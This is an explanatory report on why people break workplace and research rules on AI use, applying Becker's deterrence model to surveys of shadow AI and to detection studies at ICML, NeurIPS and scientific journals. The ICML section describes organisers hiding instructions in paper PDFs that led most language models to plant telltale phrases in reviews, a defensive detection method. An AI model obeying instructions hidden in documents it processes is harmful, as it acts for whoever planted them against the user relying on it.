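# Rule-breaking in AI use and which AI governance measures can be enforced

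## What makes a rule on AI enforceable

AI governance consists of the rules, duties and technical controls that employers, governments and AI companies use to try to influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. It ranges from an office memo that forbids staff to paste client data into ChatGPT to export controls on the chips used to train large models. Economists and lawyers have long asked whether people will follow tax codes and speed limits when they would rather not, and the same question applies to every AI governance measure.

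Many people break AI rules at work, where such rules are most familiar. A survey of staff at large firms by the software company PagerDuty, *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), found that two-thirds of those who had used AI for work had used tools they believed company policy did not allow. Organisations still keep writing AI rules. Vague policies or careless staff may partly explain the rule-breaking, but part of the explanation is arithmetic that also applies well beyond the office.

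### Unapproved, forbidden and undisclosed use

Two definitions of "shadow AI" depend on whether an organisation has approved the AI use, so the term can cover use that no rule forbids. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on software that finds such tools on company machines, uses Silic and colleagues' definition, "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise counts any AI technology outside an organisation's approved systems and processes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. If an employer has never mentioned AI, a worker who drafts an email with a free chatbot is using shadow AI but has not broken a rule.

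Rule-breaking is narrower than shadow AI. It means use that the person knows or believes to be forbidden, or a failure to do what an AI rule requires. In a Deloitte survey reported in Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), more than twice as many British workers had used unsanctioned tools as had used one that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. Because the figures differ so much, readers need to see the survey question behind any headline about shadow AI.

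Some rules require an action, such as disclosing that AI helped write a document or checking AI output before relying on it. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) asked employees separately whether they had broken a policy, used a tool without knowing if they were allowed to, avoided revealing their use, or relied on output without evaluating it. These call for different remedies. Workers who don't know a rule need to be told about it before a heavier penalty can have any effect. Hidden use and unchecked output are breaches only where a rule requires disclosure or checking, and they can be very hard to detect because the finished document may look the same either way.

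### The deterrence formula

For people who do know the rule, the standard model comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds the utility of using the same time and resources elsewhere. In this model, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different things. The number of offences a person commits depends on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and a catch-all variable for everything else, including the income available from lawful activity and the person's "willingness to commit an illegal act".

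A simplified version is enough for AI rules. A person breaks a rule when

b > p × s + m

Here b is the gain from breaking the rule compared with the best permitted alternative, and p, the detection probability, is the chance that someone able to punish a given breach notices it. The harm the sanction does to the person is s, and m is the guilt and damage to reputation. Becker's model has no separate term for m. It also measures outcomes in utility, so a person's taste for risk affects the choice. The simplified formula treats a 1% chance of losing $5,000 as equal to a certain loss of $50.

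The sanction s is the average consequence once someone has noticed the rule-breaking, including cases in which nothing happens. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, quotes a participant with occasional supervisory duties who had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues' AI use and expected to go on doing so. In that case there was no sanction even though detection was certain. Reputational damage belongs in s when it follows only from exposure. The term m covers whatever the person bears whether or not they are caught, such as guilt or the low opinion of colleagues who already know.

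Interviewees in the same study whose firms had banned generative AI described weighing these factors. One saw a choice between using the tool secretly to keep the job and going without it at the risk of "lower productivity and being slower". The gain can be unusually large for these workers, since a tool may also spare them steps that are slow without sight. Three of them had moved their AI use from company devices to a personal laptop, which lowers p without changing b.

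As an invented example, suppose AI saves a worker $120 of time a week, the employer has a 1% chance of noticing in any week, and the sanction costs the worker $5,000. The expected penalty is 0.01 × $5,000, or $50 a week, so the worker obeys only if m exceeds $70. Over a year of weekly use, the worker has about a 41% chance of being caught at least once, but breaking the rule still pays on average.

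If a better model doubles the gain to $240, m must exceed $190 for the worker to comply, even though the employer has changed nothing and the worker is no less honest. To keep a worker whose m is just above $70 compliant, the employer would have to raise the weekly chance of detection to 3.4% or the sanction to $17,000. Convenience erodes compliance because conscience or enforcement has to offset each additional dollar the tool saves.

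The gain in the example is plausible. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* estimates that generative AI saves British employees around 12 billion hours a year, worth more than £207 billion. Across the roughly 34 million people in work in Britain, that is about £117 a week each. Microsoft sells such tools, so its estimate may be too high, but half that amount would still exceed the expected penalty in the example.

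### Why detection usually matters more than severity

In the simplified formula, doubling the probability of punishment, p, has the same effect as doubling its severity, s. Becker reports that people with experience of the courts commonly think a change in probability deters more than a change in severity, and shows that in the 1968 model this can hold only if offenders like risk, at least over the relevant range of punishments. That conclusion depends on the assumption that a convicted offender keeps the gain. An entry in the *Encyclopedia of Law and Economics*, hosted by FindLaw, gives a variant in which the offender loses the gain as well as paying the penalty, and notes that Brown and Reynolds showed in 1973 that Becker's conclusion does not follow there. Because an offender who is caught in that variant loses more than the fine, raising the chance of capture deters more than raising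 the fine by the same proportion, even for someone indifferent to risk. Becker's assumption probably fits office workers better, since nobody can take back the hours they saved last month. The variant suits a company that would have to withdraw a product.

However, raising p takes staff and equipment, while a heavier fine costs the authority little. Becker therefore concluded that, if offenders are indifferent to risk or dislike it, the cheapest policy combines a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous penalty. Employers can rarely use this policy to enforce AI rules, because they can seldom do anything worse to an employee than dismiss them, and once s reaches that limit they can raise only p.

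Companies face larger penalties, but they may still break a rule if breaches are unlikely to be detected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to firms under India's data-protection law. A firm complies when the annual cost of compliance is less than ρ × (F + L), where F is the fine, L is the loss of reputation and ρ is the probability of incurring both. In the book's illustrative example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion and the reputational loss is 1 billion. At a probability of 15%, the expected cost of breaking the law is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of compliance. Compliance remains cheaper as long as the probability is above about 2.9%. The book concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine, and that firms will not comply with even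 a well-drafted statute if the regulator is under-resourced.

That probability, however, combines the chance that a data breach occurs with the chance that the regulator then detects and punishes it. A firm that cuts corners but has no accident is not punished. Many AI safety duties are meant to prevent rare harms, and for these ρ stays low however alert the regulator is. The model for firms also has no counterpart to m. Some companies may well act on conscience, or on fear of their own staff's disapproval, but surveys of office workers are poor evidence of whether they do.

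### Five questions for any AI rule

A rule is enforceable when most of the people it binds would follow it even if they did not want to, because breaking it is hard, visible or costly. In the formula, most people still comply when m is zero. Voluntary compliance is obedience when breaking the rule would pay and would probably go unpunished. The workplace rule in the invented example needs $70 worth of voluntary compliance from each worker every week. Such goodwill exists, and Becker lists law-abidingness among the things that reduce offences, but an employer cannot simply demand more of it when a better tool comes out.

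We can judge how far a measure depends on goodwill by asking how many actors it binds, whether anyone can see a breach, how much actors gain by breaking it, whether there is a control point, and whether there is a legal substitute.

A rule is easier to enforce when it binds fewer actors, because detection costs money. A hundred inspectors can watch five chip factories closely but can barely monitor five million office workers. Legal texts differ widely on whom they bind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) codes each provision by who bears the duty, and its categories include the provider of a model, the deployer who puts it to use, and the supplier. A duty on the providers of the most capable models binds a handful of companies, while a duty on deployers can bind every business with a chatbot on its website.

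Whether anyone can see a breach determines p, and the same codebook has a field for how an authority monitors compliance or detects violations. Some conduct leaves almost no trace. In the Bloomberg story that Claims Journal republished, Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer at the firm Travers Smith, said that employers may lack evidence when staff use ChatGPT on their own phones, and that it can be unclear whether they are doing a work task or improving their general knowledge. Third-party reporting can make up for a lack of evidence. Someone else, such as an employer or a bank, tells the authority about a person's conduct, so the authority doesn't have to rely on the person's own account.

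The benefit of breaking a rule, b, is the term rule-makers control least. An employer can decide how closely to monitor staff and how severely to punish breaches, but b depends on how good the forbidden tool is, and AI developers control that and are competing to improve it.

A control point is a step that users cannot easily avoid and that few actors control, such as chip manufacture. An authority can enforce a rule there without acting against individual users. Office AI has no obvious control point. David Chismon of the NCSC said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". Gloucestershire Police had blocked certain sites, but a member of staff got round the block with personal accounts. The force enforced its rule by detecting the breach and dismissing the person.

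A legal substitute is a permitted product that gives much of what the forbidden one gives. It lowers b, which measures the forbidden product's advantage over the best permitted alternative. In Becker's model too, a rise in the income available from lawful activity reduces offences. Suppose the employer in the invented example provides an approved tool that saves $90 of time a week. The forbidden tool, at $120, is then worth only $30 more, which is less than the expected penalty of $50, so even a worker with no scruples obeys. If the forbidden tool improves to $240 and the approved one stays at $90, the gap widens to $150, and workers again obey only if their scruples outweigh the $100 a week that remains after the expected penalty. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reports that the NCSC names approved tools that do not meet employees' needs as one reason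 why staff turn to unauthorised ones.

### Compute, open-weight models and safety frameworks

Outside the workplace, whether a measure can be enforced often depends on what it controls. Compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips. Proposals often choose these chips as the control point because they are physical objects that only a few firms can make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes twenty hardware mechanisms. Some monitor what a chip is doing, others verify an owner's claims about it, and the rest constrain or penalise use that breaks the rules.

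Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run the model without the developer's further involvement. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies or take the copies back. A rule that relies on the developer to refuse or report certain users therefore cannot be enforced against anyone running a copy.

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might promise to hold back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until it has added safeguards. The company writes the rules that bind it and, unless a law or contract gives an outside party a role, also decides whether it has followed them.

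## How many workers say they break AI rules

Between a fifth and almost three-quarters of workers say they use AI without their employer's approval, depending on the survey. The results differ mostly because pollsters asked different questions of different groups. Only a few surveys cover rule-breaking rather than unapproved use. The largest of them suggests that about a third of all workers had broken a rule on AI at least once by the start of 2025.

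### Policy breaches, data uploads and concealment

That estimate comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, paid part of the cost, but the university team ran the survey and analysed the results. Respondents came from the market-research company Dynata's online panels, and in most countries they matched the adult population by age, sex and region. The questions about work went to the 32,352 respondents with jobs.

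Of the surveyed workers who use AI for their job, 44% said they had used it in ways that broke policies or guidelines (13% rarely and 31% sometimes or more often), and 48% said they had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public AI tool. These percentages exclude the 27% of workers who never use AI for their job. Of all workers, about 32% said they had broken policy, including about 23% who had done so at least sometimes.

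Uploading company data does not always break a rule. A third of the workers whose organisation had no policy on generative AI reported uploading sensitive or copyrighted material, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 67% where the employer had banned it. Gillespie and colleagues take this as a sign that bans may not work. But organisations with a lot of confidential data are probably more likely to ban AI, and their staff have more confidential data to upload, so a one-time survey cannot show how the bans affected uploading.

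The 44% is also surprisingly high given that only 47% of workers said their organisation had any policy on generative AI, including the 6% who reported a ban. Another 34% said it had none and 19% did not know. If the 44% had all broken a generative AI policy, nearly everyone with such a policy must have broken it, unless AI users are much more likely than other workers to have one. Respondents were probably also counting older rules, such as those on confidentiality or unauthorised software. Breaking those rules with a chatbot still counts, but it tells us less about how workers treat rules written for AI.

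Press reports cite both 57% and 61% from this study as the share of workers who conceal their AI use. The questionnaire asked whether workers had avoided revealing that they had used AI and whether they had presented AI-generated content as their own. On one question 61% said they had, and on the other 55%. The 57% is the combined figure for "non-transparent" use. It is presumably some kind of average, because it is too low to be the share who had done at least one of the two things and too high to be the share who had done both. The university's own press release, Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), nevertheless describes 57% of employees as hiding their AI use *and* passing off its output as their own.

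Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Security Today's *Survey* (2025) reports a poll for the software company Laserfiche in which 49% of Americans who use AI at work "keep it to themselves" but only 15% deliberately avoid telling their manager. Many people don't mention which software they used for a document, usually without meaning to hide it.

### PagerDuty's two versions of 66%

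The PagerDuty survey asked more directly about forbidden use. Wakefield Research polled 1,250 office professionals for PagerDuty between 9 and 20 April 2026, with 500 in the United States and 250 each in Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom. All worked outside IT at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

PagerDuty reported that 66% had used AI tools at work that they believed company policy did not allow, but it is inconsistent about whom the figure describes. In the headline of its release, the figure covers all office professionals, while in the text it covers only those who had ever used AI for their work. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026), a post on PagerDuty's blog, uses the first version near the top and the second further down. The second is more likely to be right, because a headline writer could easily drop the condition that respondents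 had used AI for work. The release does not give the number who had, so the share of all respondents who broke the rules as they understood them is uncertain. It would be 59% if 90% had used AI at work, and about half if 75% had.

A press article, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026), exaggerated the claim further by reporting that two-thirds of office workers were "secretly using banned AI tools". The 66% figure measures what respondents believed about company policy, not whether they hid their AI use. In the same survey, 29% of AI users said they would not hide their use.

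Some of the survey answers may be unreliable. Of the workers who had used forbidden tools, 48% said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning. That would mean nearly a third of all AI users at these companies had faced formal consequences over AI, which seems high. Some respondents may have read "formal consequences" loosely or ticked "yes" too readily, and may have done the same on other questions.

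### Surveys of unapproved use

Most of the other surveys ask about approval. BlackFog (2026), which sells protection against data theft, asked about tools the employer had not sanctioned. The computer maker Lenovo measured use outside the IT department's oversight, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Deloitte asked British workers about using generative AI without their employer's knowledge, according to Woollacott's (2026) *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*. Hale's (2026) *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* reports that the office-equipment company Ricoh counted monthly use of unapproved tools. Anagram, which sells security training, instead asked about banned tools, according to HR Dive.

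| Survey | Respondents and dates | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | 32,352 workers in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | AI users who had ever broken a policy or guideline | 44% |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office professionals at large companies in four countries, April 2026 | AI users who had used tools they believed were not allowed | 66% |
| Anagram, in HR Dive | 500 full-time US employees | Workers who had used banned AI tools | 45% |
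| BlackFog | 2,000 employees of UK and US organisations with over 500 staff, November 2025 | Workers who used AI tools their employer had not sanctioned | 49% |
| Ricoh, in Hale | Workers; published October 2026 | Workers who use unapproved tools every month | 50% |
| Deloitte, in Woollacott | UK workers; published 2026 | Workers who use generative AI without their employer's knowledge | 31% |
| Lenovo, in HRD | 6,000 full-time employees of organisations with at least 1,000 staff in 12 countries, December 2025 to January 2026 | Workers who use AI outside IT oversight | 20% to 33% |

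Two of these rows are hard to interpret. Ricoh's *Businesses face added productivity, governance and security challenges with disconnected workplace technology* (2026) reports a survey of workplace technology in general, so its "unapproved tools" may include software other than AI. Deloitte's 31% may refer only to workers who had used generative AI for work, about 63% of British workers. If so, about 20% of all workers had used it without their employer's knowledge. Deloitte's survey appears to be the one that Williams (2026), in *South West Gen AI Survey 2026 Deloitte*, describes as a study of 25,000 workers, which would make it by far the largest in any single country.

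### How the wording changes the result

Surveys of unapproved AI use count a tool as unapproved whether the employer rejected it, has not yet decided, or was never asked. *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned*, a reference page on BlackFog's statistic, points out that such a figure rises both when staff adopt a new tool and when the organisation is slow to classify one already in use.

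In August 2025 the website Cybernews surveyed 1,003 employed American adults, and MarketingProfs reports that 59% used AI tools their employer had not approved. According to the Journal of Accountancy, citing what appears to be the same survey, 57% of those users said their direct manager knew about it and supported it. That leaves about a quarter of all the workers using unapproved tools without a manager's known support. Users with their manager's support may still be breaking company policy, since a line manager often has no authority to waive it, but it would be odd to say they are defying their employer.

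Some definitions are wider still and can include approved use. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* covers a poll of 1,020 employees in May 2026, in which 76% had used "personally sourced" AI tools for work. That figure would include a worker who found a chatbot alone and then got permission to use it. Lenovo's category, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*, is use outside "the influence and governance of the IT function", which would include a tool that a department head approved without telling IT.

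The time period a survey covers matters about as much as the definition it uses. Most surveys ask whether a person has ever used a forbidden or unapproved tool, so someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and has followed the rules ever since counts the same as someone who breaks them daily. Anagram is one of the few sponsors that asked when people last used a banned tool. HR Dive reports that of the 45% who had used one, 26% had done so in the past week and another 12% in the past month. If those percentages are shares of the 45%, only about 17% of the whole sample had used a banned tool in the previous month. The gap between past and recent use was much smaller in Microsoft's British survey, where 71% of employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and 51% still did so every week, according to Nasstar's *Shadow AI triples in a year*.

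Some published percentages count companies rather than workers. Fortune (2025) covered a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study which reported that employees in over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. A company could be included in the 90% even if only a few of its employees used such tools. The study drew on survey responses from 153 senior leaders, interviews with people from 52 organisations and a review of public AI projects. Press coverage can also change which behaviour a figure describes. A survey by CybSafe and the National Cybersecurity Alliance found that over 38% of employees had shared sensitive information with AI tools without permission. Tom's Guide reported this under the headline *Nearly two in five workers use unauthorized AI tools at work*, although workers can also paste confidential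 data into approved tools.

### Panels and sponsors

The people who answer these surveys use AI far more than ordinary workers do. The best comparison is King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the most recent academic survey to ask about AI at work in Britain in any detail. The polling company Opinium questioned 2,000 people for it in April 2026, including 1,215 workers, and weighted the sample to represent the UK population. A third of the workers used AI at least a few times a week, and 46% at least a few times a month. The survey also measured what guidance they had, but not whether they broke rules.

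By contrast, 86% of BlackFog's respondents used AI for work at least weekly, and only 1% of Lenovo's never used it. Part of the gap comes from the companies' choice to survey staff at large organisations, whereas a national sample includes carers, drivers and shop workers who have little use for a chatbot. Microsoft's figure of 51% of UK employees using unapproved AI every week is harder to explain, because it exceeds the share of workers in the King's College London survey who use any AI, approved or not, even a few times a month. Both figures cannot be right for the British workforce as a whole. Microsoft's pollster, Censuswide, most likely reached a sample with far more AI users.

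Online panels may add to the problem, because people who join them are probably more comfortable with new software than those who don't. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that in emerging economies their respondents tended to be better educated than the population, and that such samples are commonly also younger, richer and more urban. In their data, young and university-educated people use AI more. PagerDuty's stated margin of error, 2.8 percentage points, accounts only for chance variation in a random sample. It does not account for who joins a panel, how they understand a question or whether they answer truthfully.

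Most of the sponsors sell a remedy. BlackFog sells software against data leaks, Anagram sells training and Microsoft sells the "enterprise-grade AI" that its British chief executive recommended when Microsoft published its results. A sponsor can get a high number honestly by choosing a broad definition, surveying the industries where AI use is heaviest and putting the most alarming result in the headline, so these interests don't show that anyone falsified an answer. A sponsor may also choose not to publish a dull result. KPMG has a commercial interest too, since it advises companies on AI, but an academic team controlled its study and published the questions, the sampling method and the answers in detail. The study's 44% therefore deserves more weight than the vendors' figures, although it is nearly two years old.

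### Reasons the true figure could be higher

People underreport conduct they think others will disapprove of. Gillespie and colleagues made their survey anonymous for this reason and still warn that it may understate inappropriate use. Workers might also worry that their employer could trace their answers, particularly when a survey asks about conduct that could get them fired.

Respondents can only report breaking rules they know about. In the Melbourne study, 56% of AI users had used a tool at work without knowing whether it was allowed, and some of them must have broken a policy they had never read. King's College London found that 42% of British workers had received no clear guidance from their employer on whether to use AI. Employers seem largely unaware of the confusion, since 88% of business decision-makers in the same research were confident they understood how their staff used AI.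 Ignorance can also inflate the count, because workers may use a tool they wrongly believe their employer forbids. PagerDuty's survey would count them as having used a forbidden tool, because its question was about what respondents believed.

The Melbourne sample also included workers who were self-employed (16%) or owned a business (7%). Most of these people have no employer whose AI policy they could break, so the rate among ordinary employees may be somewhat above 44%.

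In the vendor surveys, the upward biases are probably stronger than the downward ones. Counting unapproved use as forbidden, or surveying only heavy users, can double a result, and only a large number of dishonest answers would cancel that out. The balance is less clear for the Melbourne figure because its definition is narrow, its sample is broad, and AI use has kept growing since the fieldwork ended.

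### Prevalence and trend

Rule-breaking is common among workers who use AI. In the Melbourne, PagerDuty and Anagram surveys, more than 40% of respondents reported breaching policy or using banned tools, even though the surveys differed widely in sponsor, country and date. Even if half of those respondents had misunderstood the question, around a fifth of AI users would still have broken the rules. The Deloitte survey covered by Claims Journal suggests a lower rate in Britain, where the number of workers who had used a banned or discouraged tool was less than half the number who had used an unsanctioned one.

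The evidence does not support the claim that most workers break AI rules. Many workers don't use AI at all, and PagerDuty's 66% describes office staff at large companies, where AI use is high and 86% of respondents believe AI policies exist. The surveys also measure how many people have broken a rule, not how often they do so. A worker who uses AI five times a day and has broken the policy twice in a year has complied more than 99% of the time, but still counts as a rule-breaker in the surveys.

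The surveys are also poor at counting workers who follow the rules. Of the 27% of workers in the Melbourne study who never used AI for their job, 14% said one reason was that it was not approved or allowed. About 4% of all workers surveyed therefore avoided AI at least partly because of a rule. This figure leaves out workers who use an approved tool but would otherwise have used a different one, and that group could be much larger.

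Evidence on the trend is weaker. The 2026 edition of the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches found that regular AI users rose from 15% to 45% of employees in a year. Verdict and Nasstar both reported this as a tripling of shadow AI, a claim that has been widely repeated, but the figures include approved use. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes the 45% as regular users of AI on company devices, "authorized or not". The reference page on BlackFog's statistic once made the same mistake, and its correction explains that the series tracks how often employees use AI, whether or not anyone approved it. Verizon did find that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, and that the share of careless insider actions involving shadow AI rose fourfold. Both findings rest on recorded activity rather than workers' admissions,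 but the second would go up with AI use even if workers became no more willing to break rules.

More people are now in a position to break an AI rule. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne researchers surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. In the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, it rose from about a third to around 60%. More companies also have AI rules. Deloitte Ireland (2026) found that 19% of respondents in 2025 said their company had no policy or guidance on generative AI, whereas 90% had reported a lack of it a year earlier. The size of that drop probably partly reflects how Deloitte asked the question or grouped the answers, but the direction is plausible.

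New policies can raise or lower the figures even if workers don't change what they do. People who keep using a tool become rule-breakers if their employer bans it, and stop being users of shadow AI if their employer approves it. Deloitte Ireland also found that the share of companies encouraging generative AI rose from 24% to 46% over the same year, so both changes may be happening at once. The total number of rule-breakers has probably risen since 2022, if only because so many more people use AI. But none of these surveys used comparable samples from different years to measure whether workers who face a clear rule have become more likely to break it.

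## What detection studies show about bans and disclosure rules

Researchers can measure rule-breaking without relying on people to admit it by examining what they write while a rule applies to them. Most studies of this kind concern scientific publishing, where journals and conferences keep manuscripts and reviews, and many have had written AI rules since 2023. Their results differ widely. Disclosure rules at thousands of journals had no visible effect on AI use and hardly any on disclosure, while a ban at one large conference cut the share of reviews containing AI-written text by about a fifth.

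### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest AI research conferences, divided almost 18,000 reviewers between two rules on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. One rule banned the models at every stage of reviewing, except for accidental use through tools such as grammar checkers. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explained in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that opinion was too divided for a single rule. About 40% of the past reviewers they surveyed strongly preferred a ban, and about 30% strongly preferred the looser policy. Almost all the reviewers placed under the ban had asked for it or said they would accept either rule.

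To catch breaches, the organisers hid text in each paper's PDF that instructed any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. The phrases were drawn at random from a dictionary of 170,000. The chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion, so a review containing both had almost certainly come from a model that had read the file. Someone then checked each flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban.

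*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phrases were found in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML requires one author of each submitted paper to be nominated as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing for this reason. ICML rejected the 497 papers for which they had been nominated. The other 108 had not been nominated for a paper. ICML discarded their flagged reviews and removed them as reviewers if more than half of their reviews were flagged.

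The organisers described the 795 reviews as about 1% of the total, but that total includes reviews under the permissive policy, which allowed much AI use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of reviews under the ban at roughly 53,000, which raises the share to 1.5%. About 63% of reviewers, or some 11,000, were under the ban, and ICML caught about 4.5% of them.

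Even 4.5% is a lower bound, because the phrases show up only if a reviewer gives the PDF to a model and pastes in the answer mostly unedited. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method is easy to evade and was publicly known for almost the whole review period. A reviewer could delete the phrases, rewrite the text, or ask the model what was wrong with the paper and type up the answer. Some models also ignored the hidden instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in the organisers' tests.

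### Three estimates of AI use under the ban

Kim and colleagues compared the hidden phrases with two other measures. They surveyed reviewers anonymously in July 2026, and they ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
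| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as AI-generated or mixed, among reviewers assigned at random | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The hidden phrases detect little AI use. Under the permissive policy, nine in ten survey respondents had used AI, but fewer than 3% of reviews contained the phrases.

The survey's 22.5% probably understates the share of reviewers who broke the ban. The researchers did not invite reviewers whom ICML had already caught, and only a small fraction of the others replied. Conscientious reviewers were over-represented, although adjusting for this raised the figure only to 23.3%. Some respondents may also have been unwilling to admit a breach. Pangram's 51.8% could be too high, because the ban exempted grammar checkers and some of these now rewrite whole sentences. The true share is probably between a quarter and a half. Pangram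 classed 41% of reviews as wholly or partly AI-written even among reviewers who had asked for the ban.

The ban did change behaviour, however. Among reviewers who had said they would accept either policy, and whose assigned papers all allowed AI, the organisers randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy, so the two groups should have differed only in the rule. Pangram detected AI text in 51.8% of the reviews written under the ban and 64.6% of those written under the permissive policy, a difference of about 13 percentage points that is too large to put down to chance. The much wider gap in the survey is weaker evidence, because people who like using AI had mostly chosen the permissive policy and people under the ban had a reason to deny using it.

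These figures also give a rough estimate of the chance of being caught. If 22.5% of the reviewers who escaped detection had used AI, ICML caught about one offender in six. If the share was closer to half, ICML caught about one in ten. Both rates are averages across careless reviewers, who were likely to be caught, and careful ones, who ran almost no risk.

### How reliable AI-text detectors are

Pangram and similar programs can make two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. False alarms on purely human writing now seem rare. NeurIPS (2026), another large AI conference, cites audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%, and in its own check Pangram gave no high scores to 159 papers published before ChatGPT. But even a 0.1% rate would wrongly flag about 53 of the 53,000 reviews under ICML's ban, which is one reason to prefer hidden phrases, as the organisers did.

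Misses are more common and harder to count. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested two popular detectors, GPTZero and ZeroGPT, on abstracts that ChatGPT had polished. The detectors rarely mistook human text for AI text but missed much of the AI text. A simple classifier the researchers trained on scientific abstracts did better than both. No detector can find AI use that leaves no trace in the wording. At ICML, 41% of surveyed reviewers under the permissive policy had used AI to check a paper's technical correctness, which a reviewer can do while still writing every word of the review.

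The results also depend on the detector's settings, such as passage length. For its 2026 track of position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, NeurIPS required authors to write the text themselves and to attest that they had used AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes. Pangram divides a paper into passages, decides whether each contains AI-generated text and reports the percentage that do. With its default passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of the submissions scored at least 90%. With passages of about 100 words, only 12.7% did. Shorter passages make it less likely that a few AI-written sentences will cause a whole page to be flagged, but they also lead the detector to miss more AI-written text. In this setting, three of ten papers that ChatGPT had written for the test scored below 90%.

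NeurIPS used the shorter passages and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total. It applied a lower threshold to authors who had denied using AI or declared nothing. For another 123 papers, it asked authors for a version history showing that the ideas were theirs before they used AI on the text. Because the organisers chose cautious thresholds, the rejections are better evidence of widespread breaches than any single Pangram percentage.

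Rules that permit some AI use are the hardest to police with detectors. Saha and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they often classed a human review as AI-written after a model had only polished it. NeurIPS got a better result from Pangram, which flagged none of its examples of permitted editing, but the test used only ten text samples. A third AI conference, ICLR, requires authors and reviewers to disclose AI use and treats a detector's result only as a reason to look more closely. It acts when a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence, such as invented references.

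These errors matter less when researchers compare groups than when they accuse individuals. If a detector misses half of the AI text at every journal, it will understate AI use everywhere but can still show where use is growing faster.

### Disclosure rules at 5,114 journals

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, compared journals with and without AI policies. Their study, which appeared in *PNAS* in 2026, covers 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. They estimated the proportion of AI-assisted writing in each group from statistical patterns in the abstracts. It rose sharply from 2023, at the same rate in both groups. Three other detection methods showed the same pattern, although one was ZeroGPT, which had done poorly in Bao and colleagues' test.

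We can infer little about rule-breaking from that parallel growth, because hardly any of the policies forbid AI. When He and Bu collected them in January 2025, 3,556 journals allowed AI if authors disclosed it, 1,529 did not mention it, 2 allowed it without disclosure and 27 banned it. Among journals with a disclosure rule, 96.8% allowed AI for writing and editing. An author who polished an abstract with ChatGPT and disclosed it was following the rule but still added to the "surge" in the study's title. He and Bu could not test whether bans work because only 27 journals had one, and they grouped these journals with the rest.

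Disclosure is a better test of compliance, and journals do much worse on it. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later, when the estimated share of AI-assisted writing was roughly 17%, about 40 times as high.

The policies don't seem to have caused even this small amount of disclosure. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use came from journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one. If about 70% of the sampled papers also came from journals with a policy, authors were no more likely to disclose AI use at those journals than at the others.

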